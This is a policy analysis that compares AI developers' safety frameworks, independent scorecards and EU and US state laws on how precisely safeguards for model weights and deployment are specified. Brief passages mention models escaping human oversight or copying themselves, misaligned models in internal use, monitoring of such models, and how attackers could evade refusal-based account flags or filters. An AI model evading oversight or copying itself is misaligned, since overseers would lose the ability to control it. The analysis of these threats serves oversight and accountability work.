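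Stelling and colleagues conclude that developers specify security measures more precisely than deployment measures, citing best scores of 74% for security and 40% for deployment. They suggest that security teams can draw on established cybersecurity protocols, while deployment safety for AI has no comparable precedents.

That explanation is plausible for Amazon and Microsoft, whose large cloud businesses already have to explain their security to customers. It fits the other developers less well. Five of the twelve developers score higher on security measures than on deployment measures, five score lower, and Anthropic and OpenAI score the same on both. The median scores are also close, at 27.5% for security and 25% for deployment.

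Developers can draw on established practice to write precise security clauses, but most haven't. They could improve theirs by adapting Amazon's. For deployment clauses, they would still have to invent a lot even if they started from the best existing ones. Some deployment measures have precedents, such as banks' identity checks and fraud monitoring, but it is harder to find a precedent for measuring how well a model resists jailbreaks.

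### How far to trust the scores

Small differences between scores mean little. Google scored 40% for deployment measures and Microsoft 25%, but the whole gap comes from a single judgement. The raters gave Google 50% for defining its measures and Microsoft 25%, the next step down on the scale.

Some of the judgements are also debatable. Stelling and colleagues gave Google 50% for setting a quantitative security target, far more than any other developer, because its framework refers to RAND's security levels. But the version of the framework they scored already excluded RAND's benchmarks, which contain most of the numbers, so the score seems generous.

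The study also found that no developer set a measurable limit for its deployment measures, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks. It does not cover the limit of 1 in 20 restricted queries that xAI's framework included by December 2025, or xAI's removal of that limit by June 2026.

Stelling and colleagues disclose in a footnote that SaferAI helped write G42's framework. That framework came third overall and received the highest score for its security target. A framework written with help from the people who design the criteria would probably score well even with fair marking, so the connection doesn't show that Stelling and colleagues favoured G42. They publish the quotations and reasoning behind every score, so readers can check G42's.

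The study covers only what companies promise, and what they do may differ. For example, xAI initially released Grok 4 without a model card, even though it promised in its framework to share test results.

The study's age is a more practical problem. Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI have replaced the frameworks it scored, so of the five leading developers, only OpenAI still uses the version that was scored. SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), and those ratings are the place to start for a current score.

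### Clauses from less familiar frameworks

Amazon's security section is almost three pages long. It names AES-256 GCM, a widely used encryption method, and a key management service certified to Level 3 of a US government standard. An auditor could check both from technical records and certificates. Amazon also uses formal methods (mathematical proofs about how software behaves) to verify some of its security. This is the strongest evidence Stelling and colleagues found for any company's security measures. But encryption does little against an employee with permission to read the decrypted weights.

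Amazon is much less exact about what happens when a model crosses one of its capability thresholds. In the text METR quotes, the development team "will apply appropriate safeguards". "Will" makes this a firm promise, but Amazon doesn't say which of its deployment measures apply at which capability level. If the team added one weak filter and called it appropriate, an outsider could object but couldn't name a required measure that the team had left out.

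G42's goal at one of its security levels is that it must be "highly unlikely" that a malicious person or organisation, including a state-sponsored attacker, could obtain the weights. That goes further than Google's SL2+, but it doesn't distinguish a routine operation by a minor state from a top-priority operation by a leading one.

xAI's framework of August 2025 is at the other extreme. It says that the company has "implemented appropriate information security standards" without describing them. The claim would be true of almost any company that had chosen some standards and thought them suitable.

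NVIDIA calculates a risk score from "likelihood x severity x observability". A formula like this can make a judgement look more exact than it is. Suppose two reviewers rate each factor from 1 to 5. If one gives every factor a 3 and the other gives every factor a 4, their scores are 27 and 64, although they differ by only one point on each factor. If the required safeguards depend on the score, NVIDIA needs to define each rating as carefully as the formula.

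Microsoft specifies the risk levels that trigger safeguards more precisely than the safeguards themselves. For weapons, it describes four levels of risk by who gets help and with what. For example, a model reaches the high level if it gives someone with a scientific education but no specialist expertise meaningful help in making a known weapon. Two experts could design similar tests from this description, though they might disagree about what counts as "meaningful". Microsoft lists its deployment measures without assigning them to levels, so it is harder to predict which ones would apply at a given level.

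Naver specifies when it will evaluate its models but describes no security measures. It repeats its evaluations every three months, or when performance increases sixfold, and its board or risk management committee makes the final decision. Stelling and colleagues gave it 90% for the frequency of its evaluations and 0% for its security measures. An outsider could use the framework to show that Naver had missed an evaluation, but not that it had protected its model weights badly.

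A developer can also avoid specifying a safeguard by leaving the risk out of its framework. Cohere excludes nuclear and radiological weapons, and models that act or copy themselves without human control. It argues that studies of these dangers are "limited in their methodological maturity and transparency". Even if that criticism is fair, the exclusion means that the framework would require no particular safeguard if a Cohere model did develop such an ability.

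Magic, the smallest of these companies, lists four dangers and gives what it calls illustrative levels of ability that would require "strong mitigations". It says little about what those mitigations would be. It promises to develop detailed tests before it deploys frontier models for programming.

### The current texts side by side

The rows for the five leading developers use the latest frameworks known at the start of December 2026, except where the table gives an earlier date. The other seven rows use the texts that METR and Stelling et al. examined in 2025, which the companies may have revised since.

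| Developer and date of text | Security measures | Deployment measures | Adequacy standard | Who judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4, 2026 | Unnamed controls in the ASL-3 entry | Named measures, with an earlier filter as the minimum | At least as strong as existing ASL-3 protections | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| OpenAI, version 2, April 2025 | Named practices in an "illustrative" appendix | A choice of three claims to prove | "Sufficiently minimize" the risk | Leadership, though the board can reverse its decision |
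| Google, version 3.1, April 2026 | RAND's goals, or other security that Google finds adequate | A process of building, testing and review | "Acceptable" remaining risk | A "governance function" that Google doesn't name |
| Meta, version 2, April 2026 | General access controls and protections | Processes, with one measurable target as an example | Risk "moderate or lower" | One or both of two officers |
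| xAI, June 2026 | "Appropriate" standards (August 2025 text) | A process, without the earlier numerical limits | An "overall judgment" of the evidence | No clear authority (August 2025 text) |
| Microsoft, 2025 | Named measures for high-risk models | A general list | "Effectively reduce" harms | Senior executives |
| Amazon, 2025 | Named measures, including encryption standards | A general list | "Appropriately mitigate" risks | Senior leadership receives the results |
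| NVIDIA, 2025 | Partly defined measures | Little detail | A calculated risk score | A business unit leader, at the second-highest score |
| Cohere, 2025 | Little detail | A general list | Ratings of likelihood and severity | Chief Scientist |
| G42, 2025 | Goals and measures for each level | Named measures for three of four levels | At one level, theft "highly unlikely" | A board of four senior officers |
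| Naver, 2025 | None | Little detail, but no release of high-risk systems | Naver's own risk rating | Board or risk management committee |
| Magic, 2025 | Little detail | Little detail | "Strong mitigations" | Unclear, though an internal team runs the tests |

Most of the standards in the fourth column depend on an adjective or adverb that the company interprets for itself. The people named to judge whether the standards are met are all the company's own executives or directors. G42 comes closest to an outside check because it commits to annual external audits of whether it follows its framework. Auditors still need definite requirements to check against, and G42 provides more of these for security than most companies do.

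The table omits DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud in China, and Mistral in France, because none of them had published a safety framework by 3 June 2026, when the Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence. The three Chinese companies have signed voluntary commitments from a research institute under China's industry ministry. These include defining "realistic safety risk baselines" and running regular penetration tests. Mistral agreed to produce a framework when it signed the Seoul commitments, but those commitments are not a substitute for one.

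### How developers keep their options open

Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had replaced a definite promise with a looser one. During the study, Google moved from version 2.0 to version 3.0 of its framework, and xAI replaced its draft of February 2025 with a new text in August:

| Subject | Earlier text | Later text |
|---|---|---|
| Google: who approves decisions | Three councils, each named | The "appropriate governance function" |
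| Google: acceleration of AI research | For example, twice the rate of 2020–2024 | Faster than "historical rates" |
| Google: safety cases | Google will update them through further testing | Google may update them "if deemed necessary" |
| xAI: outside testing of safeguards | A commitment to have it done | Outside teams may receive unredacted publications |
| xAI: contacting law enforcement | Immediately | xAI "may notify" them |

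The first change matters most to an auditor, because under version 2.0 someone with access to Google's records could have asked for the minutes of a particular council.

These edits don't prove that either company became less careful. Google could have kept the same councils and stopped naming them because it planned to reorganise. Stelling and colleagues mainly object that the companies gave no clear justification, so outsiders can't tell whether the changes reflect lessons learned or weaker commitments. They contrast this with Anthropic, which explained at length why it dropped its unilateral commitment to pause.

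Promises to stop work also tend to be vague. No developer scored above 50% on this criterion, and eight of the twelve scored 25% or less. xAI was among the four with the highest score, even though it says only that it "may temporarily fully shut down" a system.

Anthropic, like Google and OpenAI, has tied some requirements to what competitors do. In the version of its framework that the study examined, Anthropic said it might lower its required safeguards if another developer released an equally dangerous model without them. Such clauses can let companies lower their protections together, but the Frontier Model Forum has argued that fixed thresholds could put careful companies at a disadvantage.

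### Where the raters disagree

METR records which subjects each policy covers, without scoring how well. It found deployment measures in all twelve policies and security for model weights in all but Naver's. A policy can be counted as covering security without specifying what the developer will do. xAI's policy is counted, for example, but Stelling and colleagues gave its single sentence about "appropriate" standards a score of 0%. Readers who use a table like METR's should therefore check the clause itself.

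The two comparisons conflict more directly on stopping development. METR lists Google, but not xAI, among the eight developers that set conditions for halting it. Stelling and colleagues gave xAI 50% for its policy on pausing and Google only 10%. Part of the difference may come from their criteria. METR looked for any conditions under which a developer would stop, while the SaferAI criterion is whether it would pause if its safeguards fell short and stay paused until they improved. Still, rating xAI's "may temporarily fully shut down" as highly as OpenAI's promise to halt gives a lot of weight to a sentence that doesn't commit xAI to anything.

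The Future of Life Institute asked a panel of seven experts to grade companies in six areas, one of which is safety frameworks. Not every expert graded every area, and each could decide how much weight to give the evidence. These are the panel's grades for frameworks, alongside those in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025):

| Developer | December 2025 | July 2026 |
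|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C |
| Meta | D+ | C- |
| xAI | D+ | D |
| Z.ai | D- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | F | D- |
| DeepSeek | F | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | F |

Anthropic's grade rose after it dropped its unconditional commitment to pause, although one reviewer wrote that this retreat "has undermined safety frameworks across the board". The panel praised Anthropic for its detailed definitions and its provisions for outside review. A single grade combines how much a framework explains with how much it requires, so it can rise even when a developer weakens an important promise.

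The grades also reflect factors other than the frameworks. Alibaba Cloud moved from F to D- without publishing a framework, an improvement the Future of Life Institute partly credits to the company's dedicated safety team. The panel's evidence for xAI lists the August 2025 framework, although the company had published a newer one in December. xAI's D is therefore little guide to the quality of the framework now in force.

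Raters disagree about Google and Meta as well. The panel put Google ahead, as did the scorecard AI Lab Watch, which gave Google 20% and Meta 5%. In the SaferAI study, Meta scored higher overall, with 21% to Google's 20%. Stelling and colleagues explain that they scored only the frameworks, and that Meta's was more explicit about how harm could occur and how the company would monitor released models. On safeguards and their monitoring, however, they also put Google ahead, by 27% to 20%.

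Agreement between the index and the SaferAI study is weaker confirmation than agreement between two independent assessments would be, because the Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators and drew on its evidence. The institute's own panel chose the grades, but if SaferAI overlooked a clause, the panel could easily have overlooked it too.

*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, an earlier proposal by Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, set out seven criteria and 21 indicators, with grades from A to F, but left it to others to apply them. It suggests that a rater could combine scores differently, by multiplying those for a framework's effectiveness, the company's adherence to it, and the assurance it gives outsiders. A zero in any of the three would then make the whole result zero, whereas an average can let a strong score in one area offset a failure in another.

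Multiplying scores instead of averaging them would also suit security and deployment measures, since deployment measures depend so heavily on security. xAI's scores of 0% and 19% average 9.5%, but their product is zero. A zero is harsh on a company that may have good security it didn't describe, but it better reflects what an outsider can rely on from the text.

Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung also argue that companies shouldn't "grade their own homework". They want governments to decide whether a framework is adequate, with help from academics and civil society. A non-profit can embarrass a company by giving its framework a poor letter grade, but it can't require the company to replace words like "appropriate" with numbers.

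## Checking the text against what the law requires

Laws differ in how much detail about safeguards they let a government demand. Some require a company to describe its safeguards, others set a minimum level of protection, and a few provide for outside checks. A company with weak safeguards can comply with a law that only requires a description, as long as it describes them honestly.

These were the main laws at the start of December 2026:

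| Law | Description of safeguards | Minimum level of protection | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | Detailed, but mostly for the regulator | "Adequate" cybersecurity in the Act; specific measures in the Code | The European Commission can investigate, and outside evaluators test models, with exceptions |
| California, SB 53 | How the company "approaches" ten subjects | None | None |
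| New York, RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | The same ten subjects, "in detail" | None | None, though a state office can write further rules |
| Illinois, SB 315, in stages from 1 January 2027 | Almost the same as California | None | An independent audit every year from 2028 |
| California, SB 813 and AB 1405 | None | None | Voluntary, with state standards for the auditors |

### The European Union

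The AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose a "systemic risk". It presumes this risk in any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of the threshold in the American state laws. The company must assess and reduce these risks and provide an adequate level of cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. "Adequate" is no more exact than the words developers choose for themselves, but under the Act the company does not have the final say on what it means.

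Most of the detail is in the Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025). CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls this chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models. Companies don't have to sign the Code, and the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that they can show in other ways that they comply with the Act. A company that does so has more freedom, but it must persuade the Commission that its approach is good enough.

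For security, signatories have to set a goal that identifies the attackers they intend to stop. The goal must cover insiders and outside attackers who don't work for a state, and each signatory decides whether to add others, such as foreign intelligence services. The Code also lists measures, each with an objective. For example, a signatory should keep a register of every device and location that holds unreleased weights, encrypt the weights with at least 256-bit security, and let only staff who need access into the data centre. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, points out that these duties last for the model's entire lifecycle, including the period before release.

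A signatory may replace a listed measure with an alternative that achieves the same objective. Suppose a company uses software that automatically finds copies of the weights instead of keeping the register. The objective is to account for every copy, so the company has to show that the software finds them all. This is close to the arrangement suggested earlier for RAND's SL3 benchmark, except that no outside assessor has to approve the substitute first.

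Some of the Code's security provisions are looser. Signatories may phase in the measures as their models become more capable, and they don't have to protect a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. This exemption is sensible, since a thief would have little reason to steal the weaker model, but it depends on the company comparing the two models fairly.

Like the best company frameworks, the Code is less precise about deployment measures than about security. A signatory's safeguards must be "appropriate", which includes being robust enough against attacks such as jailbreaks. The Code gives examples of safeguards, such as filtering the training data and releasing a model in stages, but sets no threshold for judging whether they are adequate.

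"Appropriate" does set some standard, since signatories recognise that it will often require "at least the state of the art", unless a less advanced measure can conclusively rule out the risk. The Code defines the state of the art as going beyond accepted best practice, so matching an average competitor isn't enough. If one company's filters withstand 3,000 hours of expert attacks and another's fail after 30, the second company would struggle to call its filters appropriate.

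Outsiders rarely have the figures to make such a comparison. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, is better placed because signatories send it their full frameworks and a report on each model. The public gets summaries at most, without anything that would weaken the safeguards or reveal sensitive business information. So if a company's public summary, such as OpenAI's governance framework, contains only general phrases, that doesn't prove the company has broken the Code.

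The full framework must define tiers of risk, including at least one that the company's model hasn't reached, and describe the safeguards needed for each. This discourages companies from leaving the safeguards for their most dangerous models blank, as OpenAI did with its Critical standard in the Preparedness Framework. But the Code requires the tiers to be "measurable", while a general description is enough for the safeguards. The Seoul commitments also required more precision for thresholds than for safeguards.

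Signatories must also have independent outsiders evaluate their models. According to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on Kris Yotam's wiki, a company can avoid this if its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies or if it can't find a qualified evaluator. The duty concerns tests of the model, so an evaluator could do the job well without inspecting the building that houses the weights.

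Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, get access to models and order recalls. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In a request about security, it could ask how many people can copy the weights, when outside hackers last tested the system and what they found. The statement "We apply robust security" would answer none of these questions, and the Commission can also fine a company for an incomplete or misleading reply.

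### California's SB 53

SB 53 covers companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The law's full text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires such a company to write, publish and follow a framework that describes how it "approaches" ten subjects. Five of them deal directly with safeguards:

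- applying mitigations when tests show that a model could pose a catastrophic risk;
- reviewing whether the mitigations are adequate before releasing the model or using it extensively inside the company;
- using third parties to assess how well the mitigations work;
- protecting unreleased weights from theft or modification by insiders or outsiders;
- managing the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight.

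A reader can use this list to find omissions. For example, a framework that covers theft by hackers but leaves out insiders or tampering has missed part of the fourth subject. It is harder to judge whether the company has described a subject well enough, because "approaches" could mean a detailed plan or a general attitude.

The law sets no minimum for the safeguards. A company could write that its chief executive reviews each model's safeguards by reading a two-page memo the night before release. That would be a poor review, but it would describe the company's approach. A company that never uses third parties could presumably say so.

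The attorney general can sue a company that fails to publish a compliant framework or fails to follow the one it has published. The attorney general can therefore argue that a framework describes too little to comply with the law, even if the company has kept every promise in it. The penalty depends on how serious the violation is, up to $1 million per violation.

Companies can also change what they have promised. After a material change, a company has 30 days to publish the new text and a justification. The law does not require the new safeguards to be as strong as the old ones, so a company could weaken a safeguard and wait up to 30 days to tell the public.

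### New York's RAISE Act

New York's law (New York State Senate, *S. 8828*) covers the same ten subjects, but it requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the company "handles" them. "Handles" suggests that the framework must describe what the company actually does, and "in detail" gives the state a better argument that a single sentence on a subject isn't enough. As in California, a company that breaks its own framework also breaks the law. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

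The bill as first introduced went much further. Under the New York State Senate's early text, a company had to state its requirements specifically enough for a third party "to readily ascertain" whether it had followed them. Promising "appropriate" access controls would not be specific enough, but promising that no more than 20 people can copy the weights would be.

Lawmakers dropped that requirement before they passed the bill in June 2025. The version they passed, which AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025) reproduces, instead required companies to put "appropriate safeguards" in place to prevent an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and barred them from releasing a model that would create such a risk. Companies also had to record their tests in enough detail for others to repeat them. Penalties were up to $10 million for a first violation and up to $30 million for later ones.

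None of this took effect. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 but objected that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She and the legislature had agreed on amendments, which she signed on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendments replaced most of the law with a text modelled on California's. A requirement for third-party audits was also dropped, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026).

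Hochul had a point, since a company can't easily tell in advance which risks a court will find unreasonable. But the amendments solved the problem by removing the obligation. Lawmakers could have kept the obligation and had a regulator specify what it required, or they could have restored the sentence about third parties.

A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services may still be able to restore some of that precision, because it can adopt rules to implement the law and may consider additional reporting and publication requirements. The office could, for instance, define "in detail" as naming each security measure, the attackers it should stop and the person responsible for it. The department has experience with this kind of rule, because its cybersecurity regulation for banks and insurers requires measures such as penetration tests and multi-factor authentication. Setting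 a minimum level of protection for AI models would be harder to justify as implementing the law, because the amended text contains no such minimum.

### Audits in Illinois and California

California and New York rely mainly on what companies disclose. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Illinois law, signed in July 2026, as a move from disclosure to independent verification. From 1 January 2028, large developers must hire an outside auditor every year, which neither California nor New York requires, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The Illinois penalties match New York's. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) suggests that developers use the time before 2028 to plan how to combine their compliance programmes for the three states.

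The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in a version from before the final vote, sets out how the audit would work. The auditor needs people with technical expertise in the safety of frontier models and can have no financial interest in the developer. The developer pays for the audit, but the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor may read unredacted documents and must report:

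- whether the company "substantially complied" with the law, including the duty to follow its own framework;
- any material deviations, the reasons for them and recommendations for improvement;
- a detailed assessment of the company's internal controls;
- the methods the auditor used and the kinds of information it reviewed.

The company then publishes a summary and a copy of the report, with redactions, within 30 days.

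An audit like this can show that a company ignored its framework, but not that the framework was strict enough, because the auditor compares the company with a text that the company wrote. The word "substantially" is also vague. If a company promised 12 monthly tests and ran 10, one auditor might call that substantial compliance and another might not, although both would probably report the missing tests as a deviation.

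A careful auditor should also have trouble with a vague framework. The bill requires audits to follow generally accepted auditing standards. The American standards that accountants use for this kind of engagement require criteria that allow reasonably consistent measurement, and "robust security" is too vague to allow that. An auditor could therefore refuse to give an opinion on the phrase, or ask the company to write down a definition of "robust" before the audit begins. The bill doesn't require the company to publish that definition, but the auditor's account of its methods might reveal it.

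Two California laws from September 2026 concern AI auditors. SB 813 requires a state agency to develop criteria by 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", auditors that have shown they can assess the risks of AI. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) lists AB 1405 as enacted on the same day. That law creates a state registry of AI auditors. It comes with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, according to the trade publication CIO Dive.

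Neither law makes an AI developer hire an auditor. The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, calls the bill's framework "voluntary". Under the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a company can develop and release a model in California without an audit, and failing to meet one of the new standards doesn't by itself make the company liable. A voluntary audit can still help a company if someone later sues it over harm from its model, because an audit that followed an identified standard counts as relevant evidence, though not as proof that the company acted properly.

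SB 813 may matter most for the vocabulary it produces. The agency must convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies to help identify standards. If the groups agreed on how to measure resistance to jailbreaks, for example, developers could cite that measure in their frameworks and Illinois auditors could use it.

### A framework that promises only "robust security"

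Imagine a company large enough for all of these laws to apply. Its entire text about protecting model weights is "We apply robust security." Each regime would find different things missing:

| Regime | What is missing | What would probably be enough |
|---|---|---|
| EU, if the company signed the Code | The attackers it intends to stop, the listed measures or substitutes, and the safeguards for each tier | A full framework for the AI Office, even if the public sees little of it |
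| EU, if it didn't sign | Any evidence that the protection is adequate | Evidence that persuades the Commission |
| California, SB 53 | How the company protects its weights | A short paragraph on access, encryption and monitoring |
| New York, RAISE Act | The same, in detail | A longer account of particular practices, unless the state office requires more |
| Illinois, SB 315 | How the company protects its weights and, from 2028, an auditor's report | California's paragraph and an annual audit |
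| California, SB 813 and AB 1405 | Nothing | Nothing |

The answers in the last column are predictions, since a court or regulator could demand more. California's attorney general could reasonably argue that the sentence as written breaks the law, because it praises the company's security without describing it.

The company could fix the problem with one sentence, such as "We limit access to model weights to staff who need it, encrypt the weights and monitor for unauthorised transfers by employees or outsiders, including attempts to alter the weights." This would probably satisfy California's law and perhaps New York's. It would also be an improvement, because someone who found unencrypted weights on a company server could show that the company had broken its promise. But the company could still decide that 300 people need access, and readers still couldn't tell which attackers the safeguards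 can stop.

To satisfy the EU Code, the company would have to add a goal and connect the measures to it. METR (2025) drafted an example framework, based mainly on the Code, with separate sections for security measures and for the effectiveness of mitigations. A company that filled in both sections honestly would have to explain why it thinks its measures work. Neither version of the company's sentence includes that explanation.

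### Why enforcing a company's own words can reward vague ones

Laws like SB 53 punish a company for breaking its framework, which a company can avoid by promising less. Suppose a company promises to fix every serious jailbreak within 48 hours, then finds five in a year and takes 60 hours to fix each one. If each late fix counted as a separate violation, the company could owe up to $5 million in California and, once the RAISE Act takes effect, up to $13 million in New York ($1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each of the other four).

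The second company has promised to fix jailbreaks "promptly" and takes a month each time. Its users face far greater danger than the first company's, but the attorney general would first have to convince a court that a month isn't prompt. A lawyer who advised both companies would suggest that the first make its promise just as vague.

The fines alone are too small to explain much caution. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at California's $500 million minimum and 0.002% for one with revenue of $50 billion. The larger company would have more to fear from a lawsuit that made its internal emails public, or from the reaction of investors. The incentive also affects where companies make commitments, since a company can keep its strictest ones in a voluntary policy, as Nathan Calvin accuses Anthropic of doing.

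The most direct way to counter the incentive is to set a minimum that doesn't depend on the company's promises. A signatory of the EU Code can't reduce its duties by writing a shorter framework, because the listed security measures apply in any case. The possible fines are also large enough to matter, at up to $1.5 billion for the company with $50 billion in revenue.

California and New York also prohibit materially false or misleading statements, whether vague or precise, about how a company manages catastrophic risk. If a company's engineers had warned its executives that any employee could copy the weights, the statement "We apply robust security" would be hard to defend. The rule exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time. The exemption might therefore cover an executive who sincerely overrated the company's defences, and the attorney general would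 need evidence from inside the company to show otherwise.

Employees can supply such evidence. SB 53 protects staff who work on the most serious risks if they report a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger to the public. The protection for reporting a danger helps when the framework is vague, since an employee who can't identify a broken promise may still be able to show a danger.

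Vague wording carries its own legal risk after an incident. If thieves steal a company's model weights, a company that promised four outside tests a year can use the test reports to show that it kept its word, but one that promised "robust" security has to argue that its security was robust to people who already know it failed. Lawyers who anticipate this might prefer a precise promise that the company is sure it can keep. They would probably also keep the promise modest, so this risk encourages clear wording more than strong safeguards.

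The sentence New York's lawmakers removed is still the most promising remedy. If a framework has to let a third party check compliance, a company breaks the law by replacing "48 hours" with "promptly". It could instead promise to fix jailbreaks within 90 days, but readers could then see how little it was offering and compare it with its rivals. A minimum level of protection would still be needed to stop every company from choosing 90 days.

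### Federal proposals

Congress could preempt, or override, all of these state rules by passing a law. SB 53 provides that it doesn't apply where federal law preempts it.

In his November essay, Amodei gave "an early outline" of federal legislation with five elements: risk assessment requirements, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing the frontier of AI. Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. Because they can look at the systems directly, they could notice weak safeguards even if the company's framework was vague. But they would still need a standard to report that the company had failed and not just that they were worried.

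The most specific proposal so far is one of the speed limits, which would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using an advanced model in its own research. If the law defined when training ends and what counts as research use, two outsiders who knew the dates could agree on whether a company had waited long enough. The rule would control only timing, so a company with poor security could still comply.

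Amodei also says that in June he called for the government to have the power to block a model's release. That would give an outside body more authority than any of the American state laws do. How much it constrained companies would depend on the standard for using it. If officials could block a model for having "inadequate" safeguards, the government would decide what "inadequate" means instead of the company. If the standard were a published attack test, both could measure the safeguards against it.

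A draft bill from Anthropic that leaked this autumn shows what companies and states might trade. Mowshowitz describes it as a variation on another proposal, the Frontier Act, stronger in some ways and weaker in others. He doubts it would be clearly better than no bill, because it would preempt so much state law. Calvin objects that it seems to set an "enormously high bar" for the government to block a dangerous model. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei accepted that Anthropic could have handled the matter better, but pointed out that the company had argued for a stronger version of SB 53 than the one California passed.

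How specific safeguards must be may depend as much on a federal bill's preemption clause as on its safety provisions. If Congress overrode the state laws and required companies only to publish a framework and follow it, states could no longer require detail, as New York does, or audits, as Illinois does.

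## Checking safeguards whose details are secret

A company has good reason to hide some details of its safeguards. Thieves with a map of the network that holds a model's weights would know which machines to attack first. If a company flags every account after its fifth refused question, an attacker who knows this can stop at four and open another account. An attacker with a list of the questions that a filter fails to block could use it to get past the filter.

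Other safeguards work just as well when outsiders know about them. Cryptographers follow Kerckhoffs's principle, that a system should stay secure even if attackers know everything about it except the key. Amazon can name its encryption method because the name doesn't help anyone break it. Details about a filter for dangerous questions can help attackers, however, because nearly every filter fails on some inputs and its owner can't find them all before release.

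Even where a detail has to stay secret, the company can usually publish something less sensitive in its place:

| What to withhold | How it would help an attacker | What the company could publish |
|---|---|---|
| The layout of the network around the weights | It shows the easiest route to them | Which attackers it should stop, which kinds of control it uses, and who last tested it |
| The rules that trigger an alert | Attackers can stay just below the limit | The share of staged attacks that the monitors caught |
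| Prompts that get past a filter | Anyone can copy them | How long experts took to find one, and how long the company took to fix it |
| A weakness that is still open | Attackers can use it at once | What the weakness was and how long it lasted, after the fix |

Publishing test results gives criminals some help. If one company's filters withstand 3,000 hours of expert attacks and another's withstand 30, criminals learn which one to try. But they could learn this anyway by trying both, while customers and regulators mostly can't run such tests themselves and need the published results.

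In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its filters against biological weapons had not run on conversations with its contractors until April 2026, although it had first released models with these filters in May 2025. The Next Web reported the gap under the headline *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Nobody could have discovered the gap by reading Anthropic's policy. It had closed by the time Anthropic disclosed it, so the disclosure gave attackers little to use.

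Companies also keep secrets for commercial reasons. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, a French news report, cites details of training and computing power as examples of what Anthropic treats as trade secrets. Such secrecy protects the company rather than the public, and the information withheld can also be evidence about safety. When METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, as Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Competitors would want to know what might slow Anthropic down, but outsiders need the same information to judge how soon the acceleration could become dangerous.

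### What the law lets a company remove

The text of SB 53 in AGORA's archive allows a developer to redact its published documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must describe the nature of any redaction and the reason for it, as far as the concerns behind the redaction allow, and keep the unredacted information for five years.

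A company that removed a page about its network could therefore write, "This page describes the systems that hold our weights. We removed it to protect our cybersecurity." An unexplained redaction would be much harder to defend. The duty to explain redactions covers documents that a developer publishes to comply with the law's transparency rules, so it may not extend to a voluntary report.

The EU's Code of Practice also lets signatories leave sensitive details out of their public summaries, which they must publish only as far as needed to assess or reduce systemic risk. The summary of a model report must include a high-level description of the safeguards. But the publication rule doesn't require signatories to mark what they left out, so the public may be unable to tell whether an unmentioned safeguard is secret or doesn't exist. The AI Office can tell because it receives the full version.

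### Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, covers models up to 15 July. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", and presented its argument as eight claims that critics can challenge separately.

In some of the claims, Anthropic rates its own safeguards, so readers can learn where protection is weaker without learning how to defeat it. Anthropic thinks catastrophic harm is "likely to be mitigated" when it knows that a model is misaligned, but only "somewhat likely" to be when the misalignment is pervasive but unnoticed.

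An appendix describes how Anthropic monitors and restricts the use of models inside the company. It covers automated checks of past activity, tests of those checks, sandboxes, reviews of code changes, filters that block actions, and the limitations of these measures. The part about testing the automated checks is about three pages long, while the part about protecting the weights is less than one. Page counts are a crude measure, and Anthropic may need to keep more secret about its weights than about its monitoring. But readers have much less information for judging how hard the weights would be to steal than for judging the monitoring.

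The February report has a separate appendix on weight security, with an overview and a list of notable controls. Anthropic redacted another appendix entirely and replaced its title in the table of contents with "Appendix redacted". It sits between the appendices on ASL protections and weight security, which suggests that it concerned safeguards. A title such as "Physical security of data centres" would have confirmed this and helped an attacker very little.

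Anthropic has tended to explain its redactions with one general statement. In a report on the sabotage risks of Claude Opus 4.6, it wrote that it had removed text that would directly increase the risk of misuse, or would reveal commercially sensitive information without enough benefit to the public. Readers can't tell from this statement which reason applies to a particular redaction.

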